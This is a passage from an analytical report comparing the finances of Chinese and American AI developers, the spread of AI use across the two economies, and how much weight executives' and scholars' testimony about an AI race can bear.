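The margins are so thin partly because few users of consumer apps pay. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax's apps had about 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million paid. The apps' gross margin was 4.7%, against 69.4% for MiniMax's sales to developers and businesses. Subscriptions are also cheap in China. Zhipu charges about 79 yuan ($12) for its premium chatbot, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

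Zhipu's history is more relevant to the idea that sectoral deployment funds research. In 2025 it made 73.7% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, mainly for government bodies, state companies and banks. For example, it worked with a state-owned group in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance. The gross margin on this work was about 49%, compared with 19% on selling access to its models. Yet Zhipu has deliberately moved away from this business, which brought in 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Every installation needs its own delivery and maintenance, so costs grow with sales.

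AI Plus encourages this kind of work. Such work was a decent business for Zhipu but a poor way to pay for ever larger training runs. Cloud access to a general model had a lower profit margin, but Zhipu could sell far more of it. Zhipu's annualised recurring revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

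### Open models and the price war

Chinese developers have been cutting prices since 2024, when DeepSeek set off a 92% fall in the price of access to models, according to China Innovation Watch. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes further cuts of up to 99% within six months and cheaper off-peak rates. But some companies, including DeepSeek, have raised prices in 2026, and at least one is betting that customers will pay frontier prices for a frontier model. Even after these increases, a standard task costs 4 to 50 cents on most leading Chinese models, compared with $2 to $4 on the most capable version of Claude.

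Open weights make it hard for a developer to raise prices. Another company can download the model, run it on its own chips and sell access. That company has the same inference costs as the developer but no research costs to recover. Competition between such companies pushes the price towards the cost of inference, which leaves the developer little or nothing for research.

On August 26, 2026, Zhipu published GLM 5.3 Flash and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can compare companies that serve the same model. Within a day, 12 competitors were serving it too. By September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%, and its daily volume dropped by 70%, although total use of the model grew by 17%. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch, so Zhipu probably kept a larger share of the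 model's traffic on other platforms.

Ho and Wu estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. This figure probably describes a part of the market where hosts compete, as they do on OpenRouter. It can't apply to the whole market if DeepSeek earns $1 billion a year, because customers would then be spending over $12 billion on its models, more than all six Chinese companies earn from AI.

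Moonshot is trying to recover some of the money through its licence. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they offer Kimi K3. Reuters reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from the model on their clouds. Zhipu has similar agreements, including one with Amazon. But a court might not enforce such a licence, because American copyright law generally requires a human author and an automatic process produces a model's parameters.

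### DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek is an exception to the thin margins. It reportedly sets its prices so that a server repays its cost in ten months. A server that lasts four years would bring in 4.8 times its cost, before electricity, staff and other expenses.

The ten-month figure is unconfirmed. Under such a rule, the server itself would cost 10/48 of sales, or 21%, and leave 79%. That is consistent with Ho and Wu's estimate that DeepSeek's gross margin on selling access to its V4 models is 70% to 80%. Rhodium's estimate for the whole company in July is much lower, at about 45%. The free chatbot probably explains part of the difference, since it has around 130 million monthly users in China and takes up servers without bringing in much money.

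A return of 4.8 would pay for a good deal of research. If 30% of DeepSeek's servers answered paying customers and the rest trained models, sales over four years would be 0.3 × 4.8, or 1.44 times the cost of all the servers. The company would recover that cost if about 21% of its servers earned money. The real share that earns money is smaller than 30% because some servers answer free users.

All this assumes that demand and prices hold up for four years, which is a strong assumption. Stewart cites an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47% every quarter. DeepSeek can reduce the effect by running newer models on old servers. But if a server's earnings halved each year, it would bring in 1.2 times its cost in the first year, then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, a total of 2.25. With 30% of the servers earning, sales would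 cover only about two thirds of the cost of all the servers.

DeepSeek's larger problem is that its business is, for now, too small to pay for the research that Liang wants to do, even though it can make money on each customer. A gross margin of 45% on sales of $1 billion a year yields $450 million. At that rate, DeepSeek would take more than 30 years to earn gross profit equal to the $15 billion funding round it was completing in October.

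### Advertising, shopping and a hedge fund

Until 2026, money from the hedge fund High-Flyer filled that gap, which allowed DeepSeek to train V3 and R1 without first building a business around them. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade, so in a sense an AI application did pay for DeepSeek's early research, though DeepSeek didn't sell that application to anybody. DeepSeek has now outgrown this arrangement, and other developers would find it hard to copy because few founders own a hedge fund.

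Large technology companies can pay for AI research from bigger businesses. Google and Meta have advertising, and Tencent has games and advertising. ByteDance sold only about $221 million of access to its models in 2025, although it handled almost half of the traffic to large models on China's public clouds. Its target for 2026 is $4 billion, less than 6% of the $70 billion it reportedly considered for capital spending this year.

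ByteDance earns more from AI than its sales of model access show. Its Seedance model has made short video dramas much cheaper to produce. Producers launched about 128,000 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025, and more than 95% of those launched that quarter were AI-generated. The producers buy advertisements on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to attract viewers. This spending peaked at about 120 million yuan ($18 million) a day, an industry source told Ho and Wu. A full year of spending at that rate would exceed ByteDance's target for model sales, though some of the advertisers might have bought advertisements anyway.

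Alibaba benefits in a similar way when people who use its free models rent its computers. In the second quarter, its AI cloud and computing services brought in $7.1 billion, while products that Alibaba classes as AI-related earned $1.8 billion. So for ByteDance and Alibaba, money from AI applications can't be clearly separated from a subsidy from the rest of the company. Crediting the models with all the extra cloud and advertising income would show a much better return than counting only sales of access.

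Even these companies are running short of spare cash. Free cash flow is what remains after a company pays its running costs and capital expenditure. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. The combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion to $14 billion over the same periods. The American companies have made up the difference largely by borrowing, raising a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026. Rhodium adds that slow household spending in China reduces the shopping and advertising profits that pay for AI there.

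### Investors and governments

Google's agreement with Anthropic is the clearest evidence that sales bring in investment. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and promised to invest up to $20 billion more. Zinner reports that Anthropic can draw on the second sum only if it meets certain conditions, including targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Revenue can therefore help Anthropic obtain money for research. Some of the money returns to Google, however, because Anthropic has also committed to buying at least $114.5 billion of computing from it, and Google could regard the shares as a way to win a very large customer.

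Public investors were just as willing. Two days before its stock began trading in November, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the middle of that range, the sale would have raised $59 billion, more than three times Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter. The final price was higher, at $83, the Associated Press reported.

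Investors don't always wait for sales, though. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. By Rhodium's figures, investors in 2026 valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annual sales, Moonshot at 50 times, Zhipu at 46, OpenAI at 34 and Anthropic at 21. If DeepSeek's sales are $1 billion, as Ho and Wu estimate, its multiple drops to about 80, which is still the highest of the five, even though DeepSeek has shown the least interest in selling. Its investors are evidently paying for its researchers and its prospects.

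Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网. The 2026 sum is almost six times the four companies' combined annual sales at their latest rates. Sales grew quickly over those eight months, especially at Zhipu, but the models also improved and stock market investors became more enthusiastic about AI, so it is hard to say which of these changes attracted the funding.

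American laboratories seem less likely than Chinese ones to run out of this money. Hutcheson concludes from a case study of Anthropic in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that financing probably won't be what first limits the growth of frontier computing. Rhodium thinks that financing and a shortage of chips already limit AI spending in China, and that further growth there depends on a strong stock market. The two judgements are compatible, because Anthropic can show investors large revenues and most Chinese laboratories can't.

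The state is a much larger investor in China than in the United States, but mostly in hardware. State funds and related institutions provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. Their share was 47% in chips and servers, where banks, most of them also state-owned, provided another 14%. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state programme would still favour chips over frontier laboratories. Laboratories benefit indirectly if the chips get better, but the state isn't paying for most of their research.

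The American government mainly pays as a customer. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic now makes about that much revenue in a day.

### Whether use improves the models

No developer has published a comparison of the same frontier model with and without data from its users, which would be the most direct test. The indirect evidence is mixed, but the number of users alone does not seem to determine which developer has the best model. ByteDance's Doubao assistant has about 380 million monthly users, compared with about 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen app and 130 million for DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek and Moonshot have produced some of China's strongest models. Anthropic has also competed with OpenAI at the frontier with far fewer consumers.

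The kind of use probably matters more than the amount. When a coding agent tries to repair a program, the program's tests show whether the repair worked, and the AI developer can train its next model on the successes and failures. A conversation about holiday plans seldom has such a clear result. Business customers are the most likely to forbid AI developers to train on their data, so the most useful records may be the hardest to get.

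DeepSeek has one of the most popular chatbots in China, but half of its core researchers still label data, so it evidently can't get all the data it needs from its users. Developers of open models get even less data from users, because they usually receive none when another company runs the model. When Zhipu lost 70% of its GLM 5.3 Flash traffic, it lost the usage data as well as the income.

Users find failures that laboratory tests miss. That is still a good reason to have some users, but a weak reason to want hundreds of millions of them.

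### Whether better models bring in the money

Frontier research may also pay for itself by leading to products that people will buy. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing, and computing produces better AI.

Anthropic's growth fits this account well. Its annual rate of sales rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 and reached $65 billion by the end of July. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had crossed a similar threshold earlier, when OpenAI's revenue rose from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Anthropic's spending on computing grew along with its sales, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion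 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Timing alone can't prove that better models caused the growth. Customers may have been catching up with what earlier models could do, and You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. OpenAI's sales also tripled in the year to August 2026, which suggests demand was rising across the market. But slow adoption of older models would not easily explain why Anthropic, initially the smaller company, overtook OpenAI within months.

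China is a useful test because its best models are close behind the American ones, while its developers' revenue is about a tenth as large. One explanation for the revenue gap is that customers pay much more for the best model. A programmer who would lose an afternoon to a bad fix might pay $4 instead of 40 cents for a good one. But some American companies run Chinese models to save money, so they evidently don't need the best one.

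The GLM 5.3 Flash episode suggests another explanation for the revenue gap. Most of Zhipu's business on OpenRouter moved to other hosts even though the model's quality hadn't changed. A strong model brings in money for whoever controls access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI control access to their models, while the Chinese developers that publish theirs mostly don't. Low Chinese prices, cautious foreign buyers and a shortage of chips to serve customers must also account for some of the gap.

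If control of access matters this much, Chinese laboratories that want to fund larger training runs from sales will be under pressure to publish less or to charge companies that host their models. Moonshot's licence is a step in that direction, and this commercial pressure is enough to explain it without an order from Beijing.

Research spending is weaker evidence that a developer wants AGI when better models also bring in more sales. Anthropic's next model is likely to increase its sales, so even a company in its position with no interest in AGI might use most of its computing power for research. DeepSeek has had much less reason to expect research to increase its sales, because it gave its best-known models away. A dollar of DeepSeek's research spending is therefore better evidence of a wish for AGI than a dollar of Anthropic's.

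## How widely AI is used across the two economies

Some Chinese executives and investors say that China already leads the United States in deploying AI. Shen (2026) reported this opinion in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, an article about a conference in Shenzhen where one of the speakers was a manager at Alibaba. The article gives no usage figures, and Alibaba owns the newspaper that published it.

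The data don't show a clear Chinese lead in AI use. Microsoft's 2026 estimates, which use the same definition for both countries, put the American rate of use at nearly twice the Chinese rate. But Microsoft's published list of AI tools leaves out China's most popular chatbot.

### People

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Its latest figures for both countries are in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and its 2025 figures are in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026).

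| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Second half of 2025 | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | 16.4% |

The American figure rose again to 33.0% in the second quarter, which left the country in 21st place, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

Microsoft calculates these figures rather than surveying people, and *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Microsoft takes the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI tools and multiplies it by the estimated share of people who have a computer or tablet. It then adds people who use AI on phones, assuming that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other internet traffic, and subtracts an estimate of the people it has counted twice. For example, if 30% of Windows users visit an AI tool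 and half the population has a computer or tablet, the first step gives 15%. If phones and computers carry equal traffic, Microsoft adds another 15% for phones. The overlap is 15% of 15%, or about 2%, so the estimate is about 28%.

This method suits the United States much better than China. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft's data on China are partly limited. The 19 tools they cover include DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, according to figures from the research firm QuestMobile reported by TechNode (2026). Microsoft's 16.4% corresponds to about 160 million people, fewer than half of Doubao's users and slightly fewer than use the Qwen app. Microsoft also estimated DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89% in late 2025, but QuestMobile ranked it third the following May. The omission of Doubao probably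 explains much of this disagreement.

Microsoft's trend for China is just as doubtful. It shows almost no growth in early 2026, but QuestMobile found that the number of people using AI apps rose 85.4% in a year.

The American estimate may be low too. In an August 2025 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they had used generative AI, roughly twice Microsoft's figure.

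China's official count comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet users. China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the middle of 2026, over 50% of the population, according to 郑 (2026), *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*. This number is an estimate (王, 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*). In November another official report gave a figure of just over 600 million (欧阳, 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿*). That report probably used the count from the end of 2025.

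CNNIC calculates its percentage from the whole population, including small children, so it can't be compared directly with a survey of working-age Americans. China certainly has more AI users than the United States, but it is unclear whether a larger share of its people use AI. The true Chinese rate is probably higher than Microsoft's estimate.

In QuestMobile's data, the average Chinese user of an AI app opened it about three times a day, for two minutes at a time. In CNNIC's survey, 76.0% of users asked AI questions, but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

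Chinese officials also count the tokens that models process. The November report put the total at 140 trillion a day, or more than 230,000 for each of 600 million users. A person can't read or write that much text in six minutes, so most of the tokens must come from software, such as coding agents and programs that process companies' documents. Tokens are a poor measure of useful work because a model that reasons at length before answering uses many more of them than one that answers directly.

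### Companies

CNNIC reported that by June 2026, more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million) used AI. In the middle of 2025, about 9% of American businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the American survey includes small shops and dentists, asks about only two weeks, and was taken a year earlier. Chinese factories might also count tools such as cameras that check parts for scratches, which have little to do with the models that DeepSeek or OpenAI build.

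Companies in both countries answered the same questions in one survey, which the software company SAS published in 2024. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites its findings that 83% of Chinese companies and 65% of American ones regularly used generative AI, but that only 19% of the Chinese companies had put it fully into operation, compared with 24% of the American ones. The respondents were managers who made decisions about generative AI or data analysis, and companies that employ such managers are more likely than others to use AI.

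Elsewhere in the same paper, Qian and Liu put adoption by Chinese companies at 15%, a figure from a 2023 newspaper report. AI spread quickly between the two dates, but probably not fast enough to explain a more than fivefold difference. Adoption figures depend heavily on which companies a survey includes and what it counts as use. A company can count as using AI if just one employee uses a chatbot, however the other employees work.

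Spending should be a better guide to serious use, since companies seldom keep paying for tools they don't need. AI developers' revenue gives a rough idea of that spending. Stewart reported that the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. But this exaggerates the American lead in use, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell to customers worldwide and charge far more for similar work. A Chinese company that runs a free model on its own computers pays the developer nothing, however much it uses the model.

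### Hospitals and government offices

Announcements are the easiest evidence of AI adoption to count in hospitals and government offices. Dian Zeng and colleagues wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that more than 300 Chinese hospitals had adopted DeepSeek's models within months of R1's release, and they worried that this was too fast to be safe. But China has about 38,000 hospitals, so 300 is less than 1%, and a hospital can install a model that few of its doctors use.

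American figures tend to count doctors instead. In an American Medical Association survey, about two thirds of physicians said they used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% the year before. Many of these uses were clerical, such as writing up notes. Comparing a count of hospitals with a count of doctors can't show which country's medicine relies more on AI.

Government figures also don't show how heavily AI is used. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen announced 70 "digital employees", based on DeepSeek's models, that help with jobs such as checking documents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies had 282 uses for generative AI in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. One "use" could be a tool that thousands of civil servants open every day or a trial involving five people.

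### Half of the world's new industrial robots

People often cite robot counts as evidence that China leads in using AI. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, built an index of AI development on which the United States scored 68.1 and China 59.4. China led on only one of the index's seven parts, "social impact", which is meant to measure how far AI has spread through society. As evidence of that lead, they cite China's 51.1% share of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023.

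An industrial robot is usually a jointed arm that welds, paints or moves parts. An engineer typically programs the arm to follow a path, and it repeats the same movements thousands of times a day, which requires no machine learning. Some newer robots use cameras and trained software, for example to find a loose part in a bin, but these systems are generally small and specialised. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), whose counts most people use, counts robots regardless of the software that controls them. A Chinese car factory that installs 1,000 welding arms therefore adds 1,000 to China's total even if none of them uses AI.

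The conclusion depends on the share of robots that use AI. China installed about 276,000 industrial robots in 2023 and the United States about 38,000, a ratio of seven to one. If 5% of the Chinese robots and 20% of the American ones relied on AI, China would have installed 13,800 such robots and the United States 7,600, a ratio of less than two to one. These percentages are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the IFR's totals.

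China also has far more factory workers, so its lead in robots was much smaller relative to the size of its workforce. In 2023 it had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 295 in the United States, by the IFR's count at the time. China's share of installations is good evidence that its factories automate quickly, but not that they have adopted AI, although factories with many robots may find it easier to do so later.

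Humanoid robots are more closely connected to large AI models, since their makers hope that such models will let the robots handle unfamiliar tasks. CNNIC expects China to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies around the world, most of them Chinese, shipped only about 13,000 in 2025. The production forecast doesn't show how many will do useful work. Many buyers are laboratories, exhibitors and rental companies, and some humanoids only help to produce training data.

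### Agents and open models

Chinese companies have moved faster to put AI agents into phones. Chan wrote in his 2026 Brookings article that ByteDance, Huawei, Alibaba and Xiaomi had launched such features, while Apple had not and Google had only recently announced some. But phone owners may not use these agents, and the agents may not be able to get into the apps owners want.

Agents' work can be counted in programming, where American developers sell the most popular agents. On Microsoft's GitHub, a website where programmers share code, agents were involved in 83,000 proposed changes in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. These figures cover the whole world and may include many changes that nobody needs.

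The evidence that people choose Chinese open-weight models is stronger. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for such models, in the year to August 2025. American developers accounted for just under 16%. Chan reports that Chinese models have since overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads, and that in early 2026 people were uploading more new models based on Chinese ones than on American ones.

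Download counts can overstate use, because testing software may fetch the same model hundreds of times and many people try a model only once. They can also understate it, since a company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers. They also leave out closed models like ChatGPT and Claude, which account for most of American developers' users.

A more basic problem with using downloads to compare the two economies is that they show whose models people choose, not where people use them. When Airbnb runs its customer service on Qwen, for example, a Chinese model is being used in the American economy. Chinese users often can't reach Hugging Face directly and get their models from Chinese websites instead. Chinese models could therefore lead in downloads for years while Chinese companies made little use of AI.

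### Ding's diffusion deficit

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) that China has been better at producing new technology than at spreading it. In international rankings, China scored far higher on measures of innovation, such as research spending, than on measures of how widely its businesses used new technology. Its companies had been slow to take up cloud computing, industrial software and smart sensors. Ding thinks the success of consumer technologies such as mobile payments has hidden this weakness.

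Ding uses history to show why the spread of technology matters. In the late 19th century, the United States was behind Europe in science, but its factories and farms adopted new machines widely, and many observers underestimated it. After the Second World War, many people overestimated the Soviet Union, which made impressive discoveries but struggled to spread them through its economy. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding says the decisive factor for a broadly useful technology is how many ordinary engineers a country trains to apply it. A few brilliant laboratories can't make up for a shortage of people who can adapt it to a textile mill or a regional bank.

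Industrial robots are the best evidence against Ding's argument. In 2016 China had 68 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers and the United States had 189, but by 2023 China was well ahead. Chinese factories can evidently adopt a technology very quickly when it saves them money, though electronics and car companies bought a large share of these robots.

China's hundreds of millions of chatbot users are much weaker evidence against him, because he already accepts that new technology spreads quickly among Chinese consumers. His argument is mainly about businesses, and the newer data on businesses mostly fit it. The SAS survey found that Chinese companies were more likely than American ones to use generative AI but less likely to have fully implemented it. The DigiChina forum also noted that Chinese data centres leave more of their cloud capacity idle than American ones do.

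Li and Yin's index supports the same conclusion, though less reliably. Eastern China scores 40.0 and the northwest 8.6, which suggests that AI has hardly spread beyond the richest regions. But even the east scores well below China as a whole, so the index must partly measure size, and a small region would score low however much it used AI. Adoption also varies a good deal within the United States, as the title of Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* indicates.

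Ding's deficit therefore still looks real for ordinary Chinese businesses, but not for consumers or the most modern factories. If he is right, AI Plus may be a sign of Chinese weakness rather than the strength some people take it for, because a government has most reason to promote adoption when companies are slow to adopt by themselves.

### Whether AI Plus has changed anything

A rough comparison of CNNIC's user counts suggests that China gained generative AI users more slowly after the State Council issued AI Plus in August 2025 than before. China had 249 million users at the end of 2024 and 515 million six months later, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives 602 million for December 2025, and the estimate for mid-2026 was just over 700 million. China therefore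 gained 266 million users in the first half of 2025, 87 million in the second half, and about 100 million in the first half of 2026.

The largest jump came before AI Plus, in the months after DeepSeek released R1, and these figures show no sign that the programme sped up adoption among the public. That doesn't mean it has failed, because growth normally slows once the keenest people have started using a technology, and AI Plus is aimed more at industries than at chatbot users.

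The clearest result for industry in CNNIC's September report is that 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. A single figure can't show whether use has changed, and a rise alone would not prove that the programme caused it. Following the same factories over several years would provide better evidence, as would comparing provinces that received a lot of support with similar ones that received little.

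Much of the rest of the report is about computing capacity, data and government policy. China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, and its first cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips began operating. The country had built more than 120,000 high-quality datasets, and ministries had issued a series of supporting policies. These could lead to wider use of AI, but they don't by themselves mean that businesses are using it more.

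Officials could also easily declare AI Plus a success. It has high targets for smart devices and agents, and CNNIC already reports that 38.7% of internet users bought smart hardware online within six months, a category that includes phones and tablets people would have bought anyway. Officials who get credit for adoption have a strong incentive to use such broad definitions.

### Adoption through sales

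The United States has no national programme on the scale of AI Plus, and American companies learn about AI mostly from vendors. Microsoft, for example, puts its Copilot assistant into office software that businesses already have. Customers can cancel if the tool is of no use to them, so American developers have a strong reason to make AI useful, which a local Chinese official with an adoption target may lack.

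But sales figures can also mislead. A company may buy subscriptions for 10,000 employees and find that 2,000 use them, or receive an assistant as part of a package it wanted for other reasons. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. At that price, an agency's decision to sign up is very weak evidence that its staff need the product.

The contrast with China is also smaller than it appears, because Chinese companies drove most of the adoption there too. DeepSeek released R1 and ByteDance promoted Doubao before there was a plan for AI Plus. For the Lunar New Year in 2026, Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan to attract people to its Qwen app, and some of them probably came for the free drinks it offered rather than for the AI.

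In either country, the best test of productive use is whether workers produce more. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) noted in May that economy-wide figures did not yet show gains large enough to justify American investment in AI, and that the effects on productivity were still disputed. National statistics would miss large gains in a few occupations such as programming, and companies often need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. For now, the figures on users, robots and downloads show much more about who has access to AI than about how much work it does.

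## How much weight expert testimony can bear

Usage figures can't show what developers want, so people on every side of this debate rely on witnesses. Most witnesses know something that outsiders don't, but questioners often ask them about subjects outside that knowledge. Sam Altman, for example, can describe OpenAI's plans in detail, but senators also ask him about China.

| Witness | What they know at first hand | What they stand to gain |
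|---|---|---|
| American executives | Their own plans, costs and customers | Lighter rules, faster permits, public contracts, a higher valuation |
| Policy scholars | Official documents, and conversations with advisers and engineers | Attention, and support for policies they already favour |
| Former officials | How governments decide, and what intelligence they saw in office | Vindication of past decisions, and advisory work |
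| Government commissions | Hearings and briefings, some of them secret | Influence over Congress |
| Chinese founders and scientists | Their own laboratories' aims and shortages | Investors, recruits and official favour |

Scholars usually have the least money at stake, but they also see the least of what happens inside laboratories. Kyle Chan could explain Chinese policy to Congress without knowing how DeepSeek allocates its chips. Scholars can also have a stake in an argument. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper by philosophers, calls for governments to cooperate. Cooperation is easier to recommend if nobody is racing yet, and the philosophers say in a footnote that they don't think anybody is.

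Former officials' knowledge goes out of date. Ryan Hass handled China policy at the White House until 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. Some people keep up through unofficial talks with Chinese counterparts. A reader who had taken part in such talks on AI commented under ChinaTalk's debate that the talks suggested "more skeptics than believers", but called this "hardly dispositive". Chinese participants presumably know that their remarks will reach Washington, which may affect what they say.

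### What the executives told the Senate

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee with Microsoft president Brad Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The committee's official record of the hearing is *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

In his prepared statement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. He recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a 2016 hearing that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. The two forecasts are compatible, since 2029 is 13 years after 2016. Altman knows more than almost anyone about OpenAI's next models, so his forecast is well informed. But OpenAI was also raising money for a $500 billion data centre project, and he called AGI "a weakly defined term", which will make his forecast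 hard to disprove.

Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked the witnesses whether America or China was winning. All four said America was ahead, but they spoke mostly about their own parts of the industry. Altman said American models were the best, but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". Su said America led in chips, but warned that a country could get a lot done without the best ones. Intrator said America was ahead in computing infrastructure, but called its slowness in building large projects an Achilles heel. Smith said the race was close and would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. These answers are fairly credible because the witnesses kept to what they knew, but they are not evidence of whether Chinese laboratories want AGI.

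The witnesses also made requests, with Su asking for simple export rules and Intrator for faster permits. Smith complained that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine. Altman said it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before they released models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, saw a marked change in Altman's stance, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had "begged" for regulation many times. Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that he still thought self-regulation was not enough, but had become more afraid of rules that went too far. He may have been sincere, though the change also suited a new administration that disliked regulation.

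Altman told Senator Eric Schmitt that America had to win on products, because a company improves them by learning from its users, which rivals can't easily copy. He then acknowledged his own interest, saying he was "talking my book a little bit", an investor's phrase for recommending what one already owns.

### What Smith meant by "first mover"

Smith was talking about exports when he said the "fastest first mover" would probably win, though commentators often quote the remark as evidence of a race to AGI. In *Winning the AI race*, the written version of his testimony, he set out three priorities: innovation, adoption at home and sales abroad. He didn't mention AGI in the document, and he used the phrase twice, both times about sales abroad. The second time, he specified that he meant a race "for international influence".

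At the hearing he said exports mattered so much because about 18% of the world's people live in China and 4% in the United States, which leaves 78% elsewhere. He called adoption by the rest of the world the "number-one factor". He also said the industry should build machines that help people get better jobs, not machines that outperform people in all the jobs they do today. That comes close to rejecting AGI as a goal, although Microsoft announced a superintelligence team six months later.

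The testimony is therefore better evidence that a large American company sees the race as one of diffusion. But it should be discounted as much as any other executive's testimony. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries and opposed limits on how many chips it could send to some of them. A company with those interests would call exports decisive even if they were not.

Smith's main historical example doesn't fit his claim very well either. He said American and European companies set the early standards for telecommunications equipment, but Huawei then overtook them in much of the developing world with subsidised products. In that account the first movers lost, unless "first" means the first to reach a particular country.

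Senator Andy Kim asked Altman whether worldwide adoption was the right way to think about the race. Altman replied that he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to services such as ChatGPT. So even Altman, who had just forecast AGI within four years, described winning the race largely in terms of adoption.

### OpenAI's case to the White House

Two months before the hearing, OpenAI sent proposals to the officials drafting the administration's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan set 2030 as the date for leading the world in AI innovation, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a Chinese deadline for AGI.

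Lehane linked most of his claims about China to something OpenAI wanted:

- Chinese developers would have free use of copyrighted material, so the government should protect American companies' right to train on it. Otherwise the race was "effectively over".
- State laws were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from them. Lehane counted 781 state bills on AI that year.
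- China could quickly direct money and energy to AI, so Washington should support data centres with tax credits, loans and guaranteed purchases.
- Beijing would press poorer countries to adopt Chinese AI, so America should promote its own and coordinate bans on Huawei's chips.
- China had ambitious targets for AI in government, so American agencies should buy frontier models faster.

Most of these measures would have helped OpenAI even if China had no AI industry.

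OpenAI was well placed to make some of Lehane's claims. For instance, it could test DeepSeek's R1 model, and it judged the model's reasoning to be at best on a par with several American models, a fairly modest assessment from a company warning about a shrinking lead. OpenAI had much less basis for calling DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", since a hedge fund was then DeepSeek's only backer. Lehane pointed out that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over users' data. That is a good reason not to put secrets into its chatbot, but it doesn't show that officials choose DeepSeek's research.

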